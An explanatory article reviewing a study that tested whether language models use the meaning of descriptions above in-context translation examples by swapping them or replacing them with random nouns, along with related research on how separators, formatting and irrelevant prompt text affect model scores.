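# Do language models use the meaning of descriptions attached to in-context examples? Tests with swapped and random nouns

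## What is a description of in-context examples, and how can one test whether a model uses it?

In-context examples are solved cases of a task that a user places in a language model's input before the case to be solved. A description is a short text in the same input that states a property of those examples, such as "Examples with similar words". To test whether a model uses the description, researchers replace it with a false or nonsensical one and see whether the answers get worse. Tang, Wang and Wu (2024) ran this test on machine translation in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* and found that descriptions built on random nouns often helped as much as true ones.

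### The parts of a prompt

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, a quantity that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes as

Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The program starts with a text called the prompt, computes the probability of each possible next token, and appends a likely one. It repeats this on the longer text until the answer is complete. A description in the prompt can affect the answer only by changing these probabilities.

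In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Their model, GPT-3, correctly answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in the TriviaQA dataset when the prompt contained only an instruction, 68.0% when it also contained one solved example, and 71.2% when it contained more examples.

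These figures do not establish that the model learns from the examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether it learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, calls the word "learning" misleading, since the examples may simply specify a task that the model could already do. The difference affects how useful a description can be. A remark on why somebody chose four translated sentences could help if the model takes vocabulary or sentence patterns from them, but would add little if they only signal that the task is German-to-English translation.

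A small prompt from Tang and colleagues has all the relevant parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Translate German into English. |
| Description | Examples with similar words: |
| In-context examples | *Diese vier sind wichtig.* → These four are important. |
| | *Diese fünf sind interessant.* → These five are interesting. |
| Description | Examples with similar syntax: |
| In-context examples | *Wer ist Martha?* → Who is Martha? |
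| | *Was ist NLP?* → What is NLP? |
| Line introducing the test input | Translate the following sentence: |
| Test input | *Was sind diese vier?* |

Both descriptions are true. The top two examples share *diese* and *sind* with the test sentence, and one also shares *vier*. The bottom two are short questions with the same structure as the test sentence. A person with very little German could work out "these four" from the top pair and the word order of the question from the bottom pair, and the descriptions would show which pair to use for each.

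The ensemble prompt has two groups of examples, with a description above each. The plain prompt, which Tang and colleagues call "Vanilla", is the same but without the descriptions and the line that introduces the test input.

A task instruction is a command to the model, while a description only gives information about other text in the prompt. Older papers blur the two terms. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that Brown's group used "task description" for the words "Translate English to French", which are a task instruction in the terms used here. A label is the answer in a classification task, chosen from a few fixed words, such as "Negative" in the solved example "The service at the restaurant was terrible: Negative". Altering a description is a much milder intervention than altering a label, because it leaves every worked answer correct, while altering a label makes the example wrong.

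### Why a description might help

The expectation comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and Bosma (2021) introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They further trained a model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on types of task left out of that training. With no examples in the prompt, it scored higher than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

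Researchers had developed many methods for choosing good in-context examples, but Tang and colleagues knew of none that put the reason for the choice into the prompt. They reasoned that a model that follows instructions well might learn more from its examples if the prompt stated what those examples had in common.

That hypothesis is sensible, but instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions, and a model that does this well may not let a passing statement of fact change how it treats the lines below it. The description "Examples with similar words" also leaves out what the words are similar to. A reader has to guess that they are similar to the words in the test sentence, which comes several lines later.

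### Control prompts

If the translations improve after the two descriptions are added, the meaning of the descriptions is one possible cause. But the added lines also lengthen the prompt, split the examples into two blocks and repeat the word "Examples", and any of these changes could produce the improvement.

A control prompt separates the candidate explanations by differing from another prompt in only one part. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) explains the reasoning for task instructions by comparing the model to a human worker. A worker who understands an instruction should do better with it than with a deliberately misleading one, irrelevant text, or no instruction. If a model does equally well in every condition, its success does not depend on what the instruction means. The same reasoning applies to descriptions, provided everything else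 stays the same. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) holds fixed the model, the test input, the procedure for picking tokens and the output format, so that any difference in behaviour must come from the prompt.

The arithmetic is short. Let S(none) be the mean score over a set of test inputs when the prompt has no descriptions, S(true) the mean score with true descriptions, and S(control) the mean score with altered ones. Then

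S(true) − S(none) = [S(control) − S(none)] + [S(true) − S(control)].

The left side is the total gain from true descriptions. The first bracket is the presence effect, the change from adding a description with no useful meaning. The second is the content effect, the difference between a true description and an altered one in the same format. Since S(control) cancels, the equation holds for any three numbers, without assumptions about the model. The difficulty is in making sure that the control description has no useful meaning but keeps the format of the true one.

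Suppose S(none) is 50, S(control) is 53 and S(true) is 54. The total gain is 4 points, of which 3 are presence effect and 1 is content effect. An experimenter who tested only prompts with true descriptions and prompts with none would attribute all 4 points to meaning. If S(control) were 48 instead, the total gain would still be 4 points, but the presence effect would be −2 and the content effect +6. The extra text would lower the score, and the true content would more than make up for it.

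Opposite signs of this sort turn up in real data too. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, studied Agent Skills, reusable files of advice that users load into the prompts of AI coding agents. They compared a relevant Skill with no Skill, and also with an irrelevant Skill whose length was within 5% of the relevant one. Over 117 pairings of a Skill with a web-development project, the share of tasks solved within two attempts changed as follows, in percentage points:

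| Model | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Qwen and DeepSeek lost about the same amount in total, and only the control reveals that the causes differed. Qwen's score fell because of the length of the added text, and the relevant advice recovered a little of the loss. For DeepSeek, the length did almost no harm, but the advice itself lowered the score. The smaller figures are uncertain (the interval around Sonnet's −0.9 includes zero), and they are averages. Among the pairings where a Skill helped Sonnet, 60% still showed a benefit when Yang and Fan measured against the irrelevant Skill, so the content may help in some cases and hurt in others even though its mean effect is near zero.

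A positive content effect can also mislead, because the altered text may have lowered the score. If a model scored 50 with no description, 47 with the control and 50 with a true description, the content effect would be +3, but the user would gain nothing by writing the description. To avoid this problem, İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, credits content only if it beats both no intervention and a placebo of the same form. İşcan applied this rule to small models that were retrying programs they had got wrong. In 40 hard cases, the models produced a program that passed the visible tests 10 times with real information about the error and 12 times with placebo prompts that left it out. İşcan rightly does not conclude from such small numbers that the two are equivalent.

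However, the double hurdle is too strict a test of whether a model uses meaning at all. If a false description lowers the score because the model acted on it, then the description's meaning had an effect. The double hurdle is a good test of a separate question, whether descriptions are worth writing.

A control isolates only the combined effect of all the ways it differs from what it replaces. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how far in-context examples shift a model's internal activity, then repeated the measurement with random text of the same length. In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, random text alone produced 79% of the shift. The remaining 21% may not all come from the examples' content because, as Ovcharov concedes, random text also differs from real examples in its predictability, mix of tokens and grammar.

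### Three ways to alter a description

The translation study makes much smaller changes than replacing the descriptions with random text. Every altered prompt keeps the task instruction, the four examples with their order and answers, the test input, and the number and position of the description lines.

Swapping the two descriptions puts "Examples with similar syntax" above the sentences chosen for their words, and "Examples with similar words" above those chosen for their syntax. The prompt contains exactly the same words as before, so length and vocabulary cannot explain a change in score. Of the three comparisons, this one matches the original prompt most closely. However, the swapped descriptions may still be partly true, since a sentence that shares many words with the test input can easily share some of its syntax too.

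Reversing a word changes "similar" to "different" in both lines but leaves the nouns "words" and "syntax" above the right examples. A model that used those nouns as a hint about what to look for and ignored the adjective would score the same as before, even though it was using part of the description's meaning.

Random nouns remove the hint as well. In the random-noun prompt, the two lines become something like "Examples with similar opportunist" and "Examples with similar spokeswoman." For translation, Tang and colleagues drew new nouns for every test input. The prompts now match only roughly in length, because an unusual noun can take up several tokens. More importantly, the prompt keeps the words "Examples with similar," which mark the lines below as examples and correctly imply that they have something in common. The gap between the true prompt and the random-noun prompt therefore measures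 what the two nouns contribute, since the rest of the description appears in both.

The content effect therefore depends on the alteration, since each one has its own S(control) and so its own split between presence and content. When the plain prompt supplies S(none), the presence effect also includes any help from the line "Translate the following sentence:", which is missing from the plain prompt and has nothing to do with descriptions.

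### Three claims about the model

Talk of whether a model "cares" about a description, as in the title of the translation study, can mean several things:

- The model registers the words: changing them changes something in its computation.
- Its output depends on their meaning: the answers vary with what the description states about the examples, over and above the effect of having some text of that form in that place.
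- The model understands them: it has a grasp of what they mean that extends beyond this one use, a claim that calls for evidence from more than one kind of test.

We should expect a model to register the words of a description, because every token of the prompt enters the calculation of the next one. It would be surprising if replacing "syntax" with "spokeswoman" left all the probabilities exactly the same. Kim and colleagues make a related point about prompts in general: knowing that behaviour is sensitive to wording does not tell us what kind of change the wording produced. The content effect is evidence about whether the model uses the description's meaning. If it is zero, the model may still have registered every word, and may even be able to explain what "similar syntax" means when a user asks, without this having improved a translation.

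## What did the translation experiment do and find?

To test whether the meaning of a description matters, Tang and colleagues had to compare accurate descriptions with altered ones, so they needed examples with known properties. They chose some examples for their words and others for their syntax, put both kinds into one prompt, and added descriptions to identify each kind. Members of the group had already combined the two kinds in earlier work to improve translations.

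Tang and colleagues posted the study in August 2024 and revised it until September 2025. The final version came out that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology.

### Choosing examples by their words

For the word-based examples, the group used BM25, a standard formula in search engines. The sentence that needs translating serves as the search query, and every sentence in a database of existing translations gets a score for the words it shares with that query:

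score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. For a database sentence d, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in it, |d| is its length in words, and L is the average length of sentences in the database. The constants k₁ and b control how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score and how heavily the formula penalises long sentences. IDF(t), the "inverse document frequency", gives rare words more weight. In a common version,

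IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)],

where N is the number of sentences in the database and n(t) the number that contain t.

Suppose the database holds only the four German sentences from the small prompt shown earlier, and the query is *Was sind diese vier?* ("What are these four?"). With the usual settings k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, the scores are:

| Database sentence | Words shared with the query | BM25 score |
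|---|---|---|
| *Diese vier sind wichtig.* | diese, vier, sind | 2.43 |
| *Diese fünf sind interessant.* | diese, sind | 1.30 |
| *Was ist NLP?* | was | 1.29 |
| *Wer ist Martha?* | none | 0 |

*Was ist NLP?* shares only one word with the query but nearly ties for second place, because it is short and because *was* occurs in one database sentence, while *diese* and *sind* each occur in two. BM25 doesn't use word order or meaning, so two sentences about the same event in different words can score zero, and a sentence on an unrelated subject can score well if it shares a rare word with the query.

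### Choosing examples by their syntax

Tang and colleagues' "Polynomial" method compares dependency trees. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb or an article to its noun. The method converts each tree into a polynomial and compares the polynomials' terms.

A simple conversion rule shows the idea. Each word with no dependents becomes a lower-case letter for its grammatical role. Each word with dependents becomes a capital letter plus the product of its dependents' polynomials. In *Was ist NLP?* the verb *ist* is the root of the tree (R), with the subject *NLP* (s) and the predicate *Was* (p) as its dependents. The polynomial is

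R + p·s.

In *Was sind diese vier?* the subject *vier* has a dependent of its own, the determiner *diese* (d). The subject therefore contributes S + d, and the whole sentence becomes

R + p·(S + d) = R + p·S + p·d.

The distance between two terms is the sum of the absolute differences between their exponents, letter by letter (the Manhattan distance). The terms p·s and p·S differ by one in the exponent of s and by one in the exponent of S, so they are 2 apart. The term R occurs in both sentences, so its distance is 0. The distance between two sentences is the average distance between each term and its nearest counterpart in the other sentence, and a small average means similar syntax.

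Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so this rule does not take word order into account. *Diese vier sind wichtig* ("These four are important") has the same polynomial as *Was sind diese vier?*, because both consist of a verb, a predicate and a subject with a determiner. By this measure, the statement is a better syntactic match for the test sentence than the question *Was ist NLP?*, although the small prompt lists the statement under "similar words" and the question under "similar syntax". Syntactic similarity as measured by an algorithm can differ from a human reader's judgment, and the description does not specify which is meant.

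Comparing trees across a database of millions of sentences takes too long, so the group used BM25 to fetch the 100 best matches for each test sentence and Polynomial only to re-rank those. Every "syntax" example had therefore already been selected for the words it shared with the test sentence. This selection was strict, since 100 sentences are less than 0.006% of even the smallest database in the study.

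### Models, data and scores

The test sentences came from FLORES-101, a collection of sentences with translations into 101 languages. Tang and colleagues had each model translate the 1,012 sentences in its *devtest* portion in six directions: from German, French and Russian into English, and from English into each of the three. Each model therefore produced 6,072 translations for every combination of prompt format and method of choosing examples.

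The German and French examples came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with 1.8 million German–English and 1.9 million French–English sentence pairs. The Russian examples came from 5.4 million sentence pairs in ParaCrawl, a collection of translated text from the web.

The study used two models. XGLM has 7.5 billion weights and covers 30 languages. Alpaca has 7 billion weights and is a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained further to follow instructions. Both are small and old by the standards of 2026. The group's hypothesis concerned models that follow instructions well, so Alpaca is a fairer test of it than XGLM, which was never trained to follow instructions.

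COMET, a trained model, scored the translations. It takes the original sentence, the machine's translation and a human translation, and predicts how highly a human judge would rate the machine's version. Its scores are useful mainly for comparing systems on the same test set, and a score of 55 does not mean that 55% of the sentence is correct.

Each prompt contained four examples, which the group selected in five ways:

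- **Random:** four sentence pairs drawn at random from the database, with results averaged over three draws.
- **BM25:** the four best matches by shared words.
- **Polynomial:** the four best matches by syntax among BM25's top 100.
- **BM25 + Polynomial:** two word-based examples, then two syntax-based ones.
- **Polynomial + BM25:** two syntax-based examples, then two word-based ones.

### The prompts

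Tang and colleagues compared the plain prompt with five versions of the ensemble prompt. The six prompts differed only in these lines:

| Prompt | Line above examples 1 and 2 | Line above examples 3 and 4 | Line before the test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (none) | (none) | (none) |
| Word + Syntax | Examples with similar words: | Examples with similar syntax: | Translate the following sentence: |
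| Syntax + Word | Examples with similar syntax: | Examples with similar words: | Translate the following sentence: |
| "Different" | Examples with different words: | Examples with different syntax: | Translate the following sentence: |
| Word + Semantics | Examples with similar words: | Examples with similar semantics: | Translate the following sentence: |
| Random nouns | Examples with similar *[random noun]*: | Examples with similar *[another random noun]*: | Translate the following sentence: |

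The software package Wonderwords supplied two new random nouns for each test sentence, which gave descriptions such as "examples with similar nobody". Drawing new nouns each time was a good precaution, because a single fixed pair might have helped or hurt for reasons peculiar to those two words. Across a thousand sentences, such effects should mostly average out.

The Word + Semantics prompt is a milder alteration than the random nouns. "Semantics" is a sensible description of a group of examples and is related to "syntax", but the sentences were chosen for similar syntax, and such sentences need not have similar meanings.

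### Which descriptions were true of which examples

The same words can be true above one set of examples and false above another. Word + Syntax is correct when the two BM25 examples come first, and Syntax + Word is correct when the two Polynomial examples come first. With five selections and five ensemble prompts there are 25 combinations for each model, and only these two are fully true by the group's own criteria. The other combinations range from half true to meaningless:

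| Examples | Word + Syntax | Syntax + Word | "Different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | False | False | Roughly true |
| BM25 | True of the first two | True of the last two | False of the first two |
| Polynomial | True of the last two | True of the first two | False of the last two |
| BM25 + Polynomial | **True** | Swapped | False |
| Polynomial + BM25 | Swapped | **True** | Swapped and reversed |

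Two entries in the "different" column complicate the results. Sentences drawn at random from a database of millions will usually differ from the test sentence in both words and syntax, so the "different" prompt, which was meant to be false, is accurate for them. With Polynomial + BM25 examples, the "different" prompt puts "Examples with different words" above the sentences chosen for their syntax, and "Examples with different syntax" above those chosen for their words. Changing the adjective partly cancels the effect of swapping the nouns. A reader who took these lines literally would conclude that the first pair was not chosen for its words and the last pair was not chosen for its syntax, which is misleading but not the opposite of the truth.

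The re-ranking has a similar effect on the swapped prompts. All the Polynomial examples came from BM25's top 100, so "Examples with similar words" describes them reasonably well too, even though similar wording is not why they were finally chosen.

### Scores without descriptions

These are the COMET scores for the plain prompt, averaged over the six directions:

| Model | Random | BM25 | Polynomial | BM25 + Polynomial | Polynomial + BM25 |
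|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 54.07 | 55.00 | 55.52 | 56.17 | 56.18 |
| Alpaca | 55.42 | 56.27 | 56.13 | 56.18 | 55.49 |

Compared with random examples, BM25 examples raised XGLM's translation score by 0.93 points, Polynomial examples by 1.45, and either mixture by about 2.1. The mixtures beat either method alone, which suggests that the two kinds of example helped XGLM in different ways. That is when a description of each kind might be useful.

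Alpaca's results are harder to interpret. BM25 alone did best, scoring 0.85 points above random examples, and mixing in syntax-based examples brought no further gain. The order of the two pairs also mattered. Alpaca scored 56.18 with the BM25 pair first, but 55.49 with the Polynomial pair first, which is barely above the score for random examples. This 0.69-point difference is most of the 0.85 points gained with BM25 alone, even though the examples were the same in both orders. On XGLM, the same reordering changed the score by 0.01.

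### What the descriptions did to the scores

True descriptions helped. On both models the two correct combinations scored higher than the plain prompt, as Tang and colleagues had expected.

But the altered descriptions usually helped too. Across the five selections and both models, the ensemble prompts beat the plain prompt in most cases, whether or not their descriptions fitted the examples. This was true even of the random nouns. In several cases an altered description did better than the true one:

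| Model | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM | BM25 + Polynomial | The swapped descriptions gained more than the true ones. So did the "different" prompt. |
| Alpaca | BM25 + Polynomial | Word + Semantics gained more than the true Word + Syntax. |
| Alpaca | Polynomial + BM25 | The "different" prompt gained more than the true one, and random nouns gained the most of all. |
| Alpaca | Random | All five ensemble prompts gained nearly the same amount. |

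All the gains in a row are measured from the same plain-prompt score, so the difference between two of them is a content effect. In the third row, the score with random nouns, S(control), is slightly higher than the score with true descriptions, S(true), so the content effect is negative and the presence effect is larger than the total gain. Alpaca's plain-prompt score was unusually low for these examples, which left more room for any change to help, but that does not affect the comparison between random nouns and true descriptions.

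The XGLM result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the model uses the meaning of the descriptions. The swapped prompt differs from the true one only in the positions of the two nouns. If XGLM had used the nouns to decide what to take from each pair, swapping them should have lowered the score or, given how much the two kinds of example overlap, left it about the same. Instead the score rose, and the meaning of the nouns gives no obvious reason for that. The "different" prompt also scored higher than the true one, although it was actually false of both pairs in these examples.

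The other cases are weaker evidence that models ignore the meaning of the descriptions. Word + Semantics keeps the correct noun above the BM25 examples and replaces only the noun above the others, with a word that may well be partly true of them. A model that used the meaning of both descriptions might do just as well with this prompt. The "different" prompt succeeded on Alpaca with Polynomial + BM25 examples, where the two alterations partly cancel. With random examples, the gains were nearly equal, but the true description ("different words", "different syntax") would hardly help even a model that understood it, since it indicates only that the examples are not much use.

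In each of the four combinations of a model and a mixed set of examples, one of the five ensemble prompts was fully true. In three of the four, Tang and colleagues identify an altered prompt that beat the true one. If the descriptions made no difference and chance decided the ranking, the true prompt would come first only one time in five, so some altered prompt would beat it in about three of the four combinations. This result is what one would expect from a model that ignores the descriptions. A model that gains slightly from true descriptions could easily produce it as well, if the gain were smaller than the chance variation between prompts.

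The scores are also averages over six translation directions, so a description that helped translation into German but hurt translation into English would appear to have no effect.

### Taking the prompt apart

If nonsense helps, some other part of the added text must be responsible. Tang and colleagues looked for it with ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. They started from the random-noun prompt and shortened it in stages:

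| Prompt | Heading above the examples | Line before the test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Random nouns | "Examples with similar *[noun]*:" above each pair | Yes |
| One description | "Examples with similar *[noun]*:" once, above all four | Yes |
| "Examples:" alone | "Examples:" once, above all four | Yes |
| Final line only | (none) | Yes |
| Plain | (none) | No |

On XGLM, only the full version with two descriptions beat the plain prompt. Adding the line "Translate the following sentence:" brought no improvement on its own, with the word "Examples:", or with a single nonsensical description. Stating the task therefore does not by itself explain the full version's gain on XGLM.

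A short calculation shows where XGLM's gain came from. The total gain of the random-noun prompt over the plain prompt is the sum of the changes from one row of the table to the next:

S(two descriptions) − S(plain) = [S(two descriptions) − S(one description)] + [S(one description) − S(plain)].

One description did no better than the plain prompt, so the last bracket is zero or negative. Adding the second description must therefore account for the entire gain, or more than that if the bracket is negative.

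That step adds another line of text and another random noun, and it also splits the four examples into two pairs. A prompt with only the word "Examples:" above each pair would have separated the effect of the split from that of the nonsense about similarity, but the ablations did not include one. It is therefore unclear whether XGLM needed two strange descriptions or only a break in the middle of the list.

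Alpaca's results were less clear. The three shortened prompts gained less than the random-noun prompt in more than half of the cases, but in the rest a shorter prompt did at least as well, so some of the benefit may come from the final line or from a simple heading. Tang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble format is "relatively superior" to the variants they tried, which fits the XGLM results but slightly overstates Alpaca's.

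All of the ablations used random nouns, so they show only how the format helps when the descriptions are uninformative. Without a similarly shortened version of the true prompt, we can't tell whether one true description above the right examples would have worked better than one false one.

### The conclusion that the group drew

Tang and colleagues use "might" in the study's title and again in the abstract, where they write that language models "might not care what the descriptions actually say". They are less cautious about the cause of the improvement, which they write is "primarily caused by the ensemble format". In discussing the results, they also attribute the benefit to the format rather than to meaningful descriptions, without a "might". They then looked for further support in nine benchmarks outside translation and in the models' attention weights, which measure how strongly one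 part of a prompt feeds into the processing of another.

The difference in tone between the two claims is reasonable up to a point. The success of the random nouns implies almost directly that a large part of the gain does not depend on true descriptions, at least for these two models and this task. The claim that the models disregard the descriptions is stronger and needs its "might", because it requires the content effect to be zero or close to it. The experiment found both positive and negative content effects and did not show that they were all due to chance.

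The study also recommends working on a prompt's format before polishing its descriptions. This advice needs less support than a claim about whether models use the descriptions' meaning. A user of XGLM could have added two lines of nonsense and usually gotten better translations than with the plain prompt. True descriptions would have taken more thought to write, since the user would first have to know how the examples were chosen, and they were not reliably better than the nonsense.

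## Why would a nonsensical description help?

Random nouns improved translations, and the ablations showed that XGLM's gain came from the second heading, but not what that heading did. Tang and colleagues then tried the random-noun prompt on nine benchmarks outside translation, where every answer is either right or wrong. These results give better clues to the cause, partly because some of the failures are odd.

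### Nine benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | Commonsense questions | One of five options |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | Yes or no |
| Date | Working out a date from a short text | A date as MM/DD/YYYY |
| Sports | Whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible | Yes or no |
| Logical Fallacy | Whether an argument holds | "Valid" or "Invalid" |
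| Three Objects | Putting three things in order from clues | One of three options |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | A number |
| AQuA | Algebra problems | One of five options |
| Known Unknowns | Whether anybody could know a fact | An answer or "Unknown" |

The prompts had the same layout as in translation. The instruction was, for example, "Read the question and answer yes or no.", the headings were "Examples with similar opportunist:" and "Examples with similar spokeswoman:", and the final line was "Consider the following question." The plain and random-noun prompts each came in two versions, one with only answers in the examples and one that also included reasoning written by ChatGPT (a "chain of thought") before or beside each answer.

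The small models were Alpaca, Mistral 7B and a Llama chat model. The first version of the study used Llama 2, which the published version moved to an appendix and replaced with Llama 3.1 8B. With written-out reasoning, the random-noun prompt matched or beat the plain prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons (nine benchmarks on three models). The exceptions were Alpaca on Sports and Mistral on AQuA. Without reasoning, the random-noun prompt also generally matched or beat the plain prompt, and it sometimes beat even the plain prompt with reasoning.

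The count of 25 is weak evidence of a gain, because a prompt that had no effect would match the plain one every time and score 27 out of 27. The case for a real gain therefore depends on the size of the improvements on particular benchmarks, which were large for Llama 2 and Mistral and much smaller for Alpaca. On GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, the two prompts scored about the same on every benchmark. Tang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the nonsense at least does not hurt a capable model's performance.

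The experiments on the nine benchmarks did not include a true description. There was hardly one to include, because every question in a benchmark came with the same four examples, mostly picked at random, so they had no special similarity to the question that a heading could describe. These results therefore measure only the presence effect.

It is also unclear how random the nouns were. All nine printed prompts use "opportunist" and "spokeswoman", in that order. Independent draws from a long list of nouns would almost never produce the same pair nine times. The group may have used one fixed pair throughout, or may have filled in the same pair for illustration. Their appendix also gives 42 as the random seed (the number that starts a random generator) for all sampling, so a program that drew new nouns for every question but restarted from that seed on each benchmark could begin with the same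 pair each time. If the pair was fixed, any peculiar effect of those two words would be present in all nine results, a risk the translation experiment avoided.

### Headings as separators

The headings might help simply by breaking up the list. A model has to work out from the text where one example ends and the next begins, and a surprising amount can depend on a single character at that point. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters between in-context examples, including the comma, the hash and the line break, and left everything else in the prompt alone. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy in percent varied as follows:

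| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.99 (line break) | 33.68 (&) | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.02 (!) | 41.53 (#) | 23.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.16 (!) | 30.79 (?) | 29.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.23 (!) | 64.18 (closing bracket) | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 45.63 |

By choosing the separator, Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models at the top of the ranking.

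The spread depends only on the two most extreme results, so one bad separator can make it large. GPT-4o averaged 69.30 across the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.80. Its score with the question mark is more than four standard deviations below that average, and this one character accounts for over half of the variance. GPT-4o is fairly steady with most of the other separators. Other results are harder to attribute to a single outlier. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B sorted bank customers' messages into categories with meaningless names, so it could learn the categories only from the examples. Its accuracy ranged between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

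A separator may have this effect by making the relevant part of the prompt easier for the model to find. In a further test, the model received a list of keys with their values and had to return the value for one key. Su and colleagues estimated each key's influence by removing it from the input and measuring how the output changed. When line breaks replaced spaces, the correct key's influence relative to the other keys rose by 25% in Llama 3.1 8B.

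Clearer separation between examples could explain part of the gain from the random-noun prompt, but the largest separator effects come from prompts with a defect that the plain prompt does not have. Those prompts run a list together with spaces, while the plain prompt already has markers such as "Q:" and "A:" and is much less confusing. The random-noun prompt also marks only some of the boundaries. A prompt with four examples and a test question has four internal boundaries, and the two headings and the final line mark only the one between the second and third examples and the one before the test question. The boundaries within each pair of examples are unchanged.

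As one remedy, Su and colleagues added a description of the in-context examples: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by X", with the actual character in place of X. Averaged over separators, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 49.7% to 63.9% on MMLU, and Llama 3.1 8B from 29.9% to 57.8% on a commonsense test. The models may have used the information about the separator, but the line also introduces the examples as questions with answers. Su and colleagues report no control prompt that names the wrong character, so the gains could come from the presence of a description rather than from its information about the separator.

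Small differences in punctuation and layout also matter in prompts with proper separators. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) varied the capitals, colons, line breaks and option numbering in prompts with two in-context examples. Across ten tasks, the average gap between the best and worst format was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. Layout alone can therefore change the scores of models this size by much more than the few points gained from adding three lines to a prompt.

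Models might handle some layouts better because they met similar ones in training. The evidence for this is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of training models to be less affected by wording, finds that training on several templates per dataset has a larger advantage on templates from training than on new ones, as we would expect if familiarity helped. But Su and colleagues further trained a small Llama model on text with randomly varying separators and found no improvement in its robustness. Seleznyov and colleagues trained eight models on varied formats and reliably reduced the spread in only one.

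### The line before the test question

The sentence "Consider the following question." may help more than a heading about opportunists. Unlike the headings, it makes sense, and it comes directly before the test question, so it separates the solved examples from the one the model must answer.

In translation, the equivalent line on its own did not help XGLM, though it may have helped Alpaca. That result may not carry over to the nine benchmarks. A translation prompt already ends unambiguously, with a German sentence followed by a space for the English one. A sports prompt ends with a bare statement, such as "Deandre Ayton was perfect from the line in the Eastern Conference Finals", and a chat model could reasonably respond to that in several ways. Tang and colleagues ran their ablations only for translation, so on the nine benchmarks the headings and the final line always appear together or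 not at all.

### Extra text

Perhaps almost any additional text would have helped. The most striking evidence comes from *Spurious Prompts*, in which Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that were unrelated to a task's subject but still raised the score. A language model wrote 24 candidate prompts about subjects such as sealed chambers, night watches and classified dossiers. A filter removed any that contained a forbidden word (for mathematics, the list included "number", "equation" and "calculate"). The program tested the rest on training questions, kept the best five, had the language model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The researchers chose the winner using validation questions and measured its final score on separate test questions.

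These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, in percent. The standard prompts are general-purpose ones such as a request to reason step by step, and PromptWizard is a program that tunes a prompt to each task:

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 |
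| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 |

Length does not explain the gains, since the PromptWizard prompts were nearly three times as long on average. Coherence does not seem necessary either. Batorski and colleagues repeated the search with prompts made mostly of strings like "zq!7aa", plus a few English words specifying the answer format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.19% with gibberish, 54.44% with a coherent spurious prompt and at most 41.11% with a standard one.

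Meaning did matter when the same group searched instead for prompts that would make a model choose option A whatever the question. Coherent prompts with hints about beginnings and first paths made Qwen3.5 27B choose A 99.73% of the time, against 56.67% for gibberish. Text unrelated to a question's subject can evidently still convey something the model acts on.

The comparison with random nouns is limited, though, because the search could pick the best of up to 96 prompts, while Tang's group used random nouns without selecting among them. *Spurious Prompts* shows that a search can find irrelevant text that helps, but not what an arbitrary irrelevant sentence would do. The arithmetic prompts were also irrelevant only in the sense that they had nothing to do with arithmetic. The instructions for generating them asked for text that would "subtly induce a disciplined response style", which has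 a good deal to do with how to answer a question.

Some of these gains may come from how the answers were formatted. Every spurious prompt included a rule for the last line of the reply, such as starting it with "####" and then giving only the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5 27B scored between 47% and 83% with the standard prompts, while OLMo 3 7B, about a quarter of its size, scored 89.66% with a spurious prompt. The larger model probably wasn't worse at school arithmetic. More likely, many of its answers were not in a form that the scoring program accepted. Batorski and colleagues tried to rule this out in their steering experiments by appending a fixed answer marker to the hand-written prompts, but this helps only when the model uses the marker.

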